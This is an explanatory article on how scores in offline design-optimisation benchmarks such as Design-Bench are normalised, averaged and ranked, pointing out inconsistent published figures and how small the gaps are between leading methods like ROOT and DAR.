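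### What a score of 0.9 or 1.2 means

A reader can usually tell from a table's entry for the dataset best whether its reference range comes from the optimiser's dataset, as in Kim and colleagues' definition, or from the full dataset. If the range comes from the optimiser's dataset, the entry is exactly 1 on every task. On TF Bind 8, the entry is 0.439 in the tables of Trabucco and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025), whose paper *ROOT* presents an optimiser that learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones. All three therefore use the full dataset's range.

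Hopper's dataset best is 1.0 in Design-Bench only because the benchmark hides no Hopper designs, so the visible designs span the same range as the full dataset. When Beckham and colleagues trained on only the worse half of the Hopper controllers, the dataset best fell to 0.272.

The table below converts normalised scores of 0.9 and 1.2 back to raw units under each definition. The ranges for the two robot-body tasks are approximate, worked out from the raw and normalised scores in the Design-Bench paper.

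| Task | Dataset best | 0.9, full range | 0.9, optimiser's range | 1.2, full range | 1.2, optimiser's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor (kelvin) | 74 | 167 | 67 | 222 | 89 |
| Ant (reward) | 165 | 493 | 110 | 786 | 276 |
| D'Kitty (reward) | 199 | 219 | 91 | 585 | 415 |
| Hopper (reward) | 1,362 | 1,234 | 1,234 | 1,616 | 1,616 |

On the optimiser's own range, a score of 0.9 is always worse than the best design in its dataset and 1.2 is always better. On the full range, 0.9 is much better than that design for superconductors, slightly better for D'Kitty and worse for Hopper. A score of 1.2 would mean that the proposal is better than every recorded design, including the hidden ones, which is impossible for superconductors because the random forest cannot score a material above 185 kelvin. Comparisons with published tables should use the full range, but the scores are hard to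 interpret unless the dataset best is reported beside them.

Normalised scores also depend on the lowest reward in the range. D'Kitty's recorded rewards run from about −880 to 341, so the best design in the optimiser's dataset, with a reward of 199, already scores 0.884. Conservative objective models (COMs) raised the reward to 278, a gain of 40%, but the normalised score rose only to 0.949. If a reward of zero were scored as 0, the same gain would raise the score from 0.58 to 0.82. A few very poor designs in the dataset are enough to make all methods on this task score similarly.

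### Using the raw scores to check a table

Normalisation only shifts and rescales the scores, so a table of average raw scores should convert exactly into the normalised table. Trabucco and colleagues publish both tables, but several of the converted values don't match.

For example, the normalised scores listed for model inversion networks (MINs), 0.499 on Superconductor, 0.445 on Ant and 0.892 on D'Kitty, duplicate those of a gradient-ascent variant. The notes that Trabucco and colleagues distribute with the benchmark's code list 0.469, 0.916 and 0.945 instead, which agree closely with the raw scores. Dao and colleagues got 0.894 on Ant and 0.939 on D'Kitty in their own runs of MINs, which also supports the correction. Beckham and colleagues reprint all three wrong values in their comparison table.

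A less obvious discrepancy affects COMs on TF Bind 10. The other nine optimisers' raw and normalised scores on this task all fit one conversion, with a range of about −1.86 to 2.13. It would convert COMs' raw score of 0.649 to 0.629, but the normalised table lists 0.730, which moves COMs from ninth of ten to first. COMs' raw and normalised scores also differ on TF Bind 8 (0.945 and 0.973), although the two scales are the same for that task. Dao and colleagues report 0.621 for COMs on TF Bind 10 and 0.940 on TF Bind 8, so the lower figures are probably more accurate.

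### Averaging over runs

With R runs of K designs each, an evaluator could report either of two quantities:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\max_{i \le K} f(x_{r,i}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{r \le R,\; i \le K} f(x_{r,i})$$

The average of the runs' best-of-K scores estimates what a user would get from running the optimiser once. The best score from any run is a different quantity. With eight runs of 128 designs, it is a best-of-1,024 score, and calling it best-of-128 would overstate the optimiser's performance. If the true scores are normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected best-of-128 score is 1.02 and the expected best-of-1,024 score is 1.15. The difference is larger if some seeds produce a much better proxy than others.

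Even the average can differ greatly from the score of a typical run. CMA-ES, the evolutionary search, averaged 1.214 on Ant over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 0.732, so at least one run must have scored 1.47 or more. Seven runs near 0.95 and one near 3.1 would give almost the same figures. The typical run would then be about as good as COMs, which averaged 0.944 with a standard deviation of only 0.016. The published numbers are not enough to rule this out, but a plot of the eight scores would show whether it happened.

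The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. The standard error of the average is smaller, at $0.732/\sqrt{8} = 0.26$, which gives a rough 95% interval from 0.6 to 1.8. The lower end is barely above the dataset best of 0.565. Dao and colleagues ran CMA-ES on the same task and got 1.561 with a standard deviation of 0.896. Chance could easily explain the difference from the earlier result. They also found that the score falls to near zero at the 80th percentile of the batch, so about four-fifths of the designs scored near zero or lower.

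A small standard deviation can mislead in the opposite way, because all eight runs start from the same dataset. Dao and colleagues also trained several optimisers on only the worst 50%, 20% or 10% of the recorded designs. The scores for gradient ascent changed far more than its seeds would suggest:

| Training data | Ant | TF Bind 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the optimiser's data | 0.293 ± 0.029 | 0.985 ± 0.011 |
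| Worst 50% | 0.394 ± 0.023 | 0.580 ± 0.199 |
| Worst 20% | 0.663 ± 0.065 | 0.480 ± 0.218 |
| Worst 10% | 0.619 ± 0.120 | 0.559 ± 0.170 |

Gradient ascent did better on Ant without the best half of the dataset, and the reason is not clear from the scores. A fresh sample of similar records would presumably matter less than such a drastic change. Even so, the spread of 0.029 between seeds is not a reliable margin of error for a user with a different dataset.

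### Averaging over tasks

A task influences an average in proportion to how widely the optimisers' scores on it vary. In Design-Bench, the ten optimisers' best-of-128 scores span a range of 0.12 on Superconductor and 2.08 on Hopper. The table compares averages with and without Hopper, using the corrected MINs scores and leaving out ChEMBL because its normalised scores are unreliable. Ranks among the ten are in brackets.

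| Optimiser | Hopper | Average of seven tasks | Average without Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMs | 2.056 | 0.936 (1) | 0.749 (5) |
| CMA-ES | 0.604 | 0.802 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Gradient ascent, average of five proxies | 1.586 | 0.784 (3) | 0.650 (8) |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.550 | 0.742 (5) | 0.774 (2) |
| MINs | 0.424 | 0.713 (6) | 0.761 (3) |
| CbAS | 0.141 | 0.668 (8) | 0.755 (4) |

COMs lead only because of Hopper, the task whose oracle does not reproduce its recorded scores. If the duplicated entries were left uncorrected, MINs would average 0.679 without Hopper and rank sixth instead of third. A single very low score can also change an average substantially. REINFORCE, which adjusts a distribution of designs towards higher predictions, averages 0.17 on the six tasks other than Hopper, but 0.58 if NAS, where it scored −1.895, is also left out.

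One remedy is the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Trabucco and colleagues plot it beside the ordinary mean and the median, following work by Agarwal and colleagues on reinforcement learning. With eight tasks and eight runs of each, an optimiser has 64 scores, and the interquartile mean is the average of the middle 32.

The interquartile mean limits the influence of Hopper, but it can also discard whole tasks. If each optimiser's eight runs on a task score about the same, dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores removes four tasks. For COMs these would be Superconductor, NAS, TF Bind 8 and Hopper. For plain gradient ascent they would be Ant, ChEMBL, TF Bind 8 and Hopper, which would hide its failure on Ant. Only TF Bind 10 and D'Kitty would then count towards both optimisers' means.

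Trabucco and colleagues add 95% intervals from a *stratified bootstrap*, which estimates how much the summary depends on the luck of the seeds:

1. For each task, draw eight runs at random from the eight available, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate the summary from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Stratified" means that every task keeps its eight runs in each draw. For CMA-ES, the average without Hopper is 0.835, and the published standard deviations imply an interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92 around it. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from Ant. The averages for Bayesian optimisation, MINs and CbAS all lie inside it. The interval treats the list of tasks as fixed, so it cannot reflect changes like the one caused by removing Hopper.

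### Average rank

Recent papers mostly summarise their results by *average rank*. The evaluator ranks the optimisers on each task, then averages each optimiser's ranks across tasks. A score of 2.056 on Hopper then counts only as a first place, however far ahead it is. The drawback is that a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 1.

Ranks also don't show whether an optimiser improved on the best design in the dataset. In Dao and colleagues' comparison of 22 optimisers, CMA-ES and PGS have similar average ranks, 8.00 and 7.75. PGS beat the dataset best on all four tasks, but CMA-ES scored 0.724 on D'Kitty, well below the dataset best of 0.884. Including the dataset best in the ranking as if it were another optimiser would make such failures visible.

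The choice of tasks and the source of the rivals' scores can change how methods rank. Lyu and colleagues compare seven methods on five tasks. Their own method, DAR, has an average rank of 1.6, compared with 2.6 for an earlier ranking method called RaM and 3.0 for ROOT. ROOT comes first on both robot tasks but sixth on superconductors, a task that Dao and colleagues exclude because earlier work found its oracle inaccurate. Excluding superconductors here moves ROOT ahead of RaM, with average ranks of 1.5 for DAR, 2.25 for ROOT and 3.0 for RaM.

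ROOT's scores are also slightly lower in that table than in its own paper. With the scores from ROOT's paper, ROOT and DAR tie at 1.5 on the four remaining tasks. ROOT leads by 0.024 on Ant and 0.013 on D'Kitty, and DAR leads by 0.002 on TF Bind 8 and 0.001 on TF Bind 10. Each paper presents its own method as the best, and the scores on these four tasks do not settle which paper is right.

### How far apart the leading methods are

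The best scores on TF Bind 8 are close to the maximum possible score of 1. Gradient ascent on the average of five proxies reached 0.986 in the 2022 Design-Bench results, ROOT reached 0.986 in 2025, and DAR reached 0.988 in 2026. In the ROOT comparison, plain gradient ascent scores 0.985, only 0.001 behind the winner, and the uncertainty of that difference is about 0.005. One method scores only 0.665, so the task can still identify a bad optimiser, but it can no longer rank the good ones.

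On D'Kitty, all seven methods in the table by Lyu and colleagues score between 0.942 and 0.967. Some of these differences are larger than seed noise. For example, ROOT leads DAR by 0.008, which is more than three times the standard error of that difference. But in the simulator's units, this lead is only about 10 points of reward on a scale that runs from −880 to 341. Dao and colleagues describe their score of 0.972 on this task as a new state of the art, but Beckham and colleagues had reported 0.972 for a diffusion model in 2022, though they used hidden designs to help choose that model's settings.

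TF Bind 10 has plenty of room for improvement, but its scores are noisy. In the ROOT comparison, 18 of the 22 methods score between 0.606 and 0.664, a spread of 0.058. Given the published standard deviations, chance alone would typically spread 18 equally good methods over about 0.043, so most of the order in the middle of the table could be luck. Raising a method's score from 0.630 to 0.650, less than one typical standard deviation, would move it past nine others and improve its average rank over the four tasks by more than two places. ROOT leads the second-placed method by 0.021, slightly less than the standard error of that lead.

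A method's score can vary much more between papers than between seeds. The table below shows two methods that appear in both comparisons: PGS, which learns a search policy from the recorded designs, and Match-OPT, which optimises a learned proxy.

| Method and task | Lyu and colleagues | Dao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGS, Ant | 0.715 ± 0.046 | 0.949 ± 0.017 |
| PGS, TF Bind 10 | 0.634 ± 0.040 | 0.532 ± 0.000 |
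| Match-OPT, TF Bind 8 | 0.824 ± 0.067 | 0.977 ± 0.004 |
| Match-OPT, TF Bind 10 | 0.655 ± 0.050 | 0.543 ± 0.002 |

The tasks and the statistic are the same, so the settings or the code probably differ. On Ant, the gap between the two results for PGS is 0.234, almost ten times ROOT's lead over DAR. Error bars from repeated seeds do not cover this kind of variation. When a new method beats a rival in one paper, the lead may therefore come from how well the rival was run.

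Some tasks still separate the methods. Dao and colleagues also tested eight optimisers on three tasks of designing short RNA sequences that bind a target, with a simulator as the oracle. On the hardest task, ROOT scored 0.922 (standard deviation 0.013) and the runner-up, Boot-Gen, scored 0.786 (standard deviation 0.039). That lead is about nine times its standard error. The other six methods all scored below 0.5.
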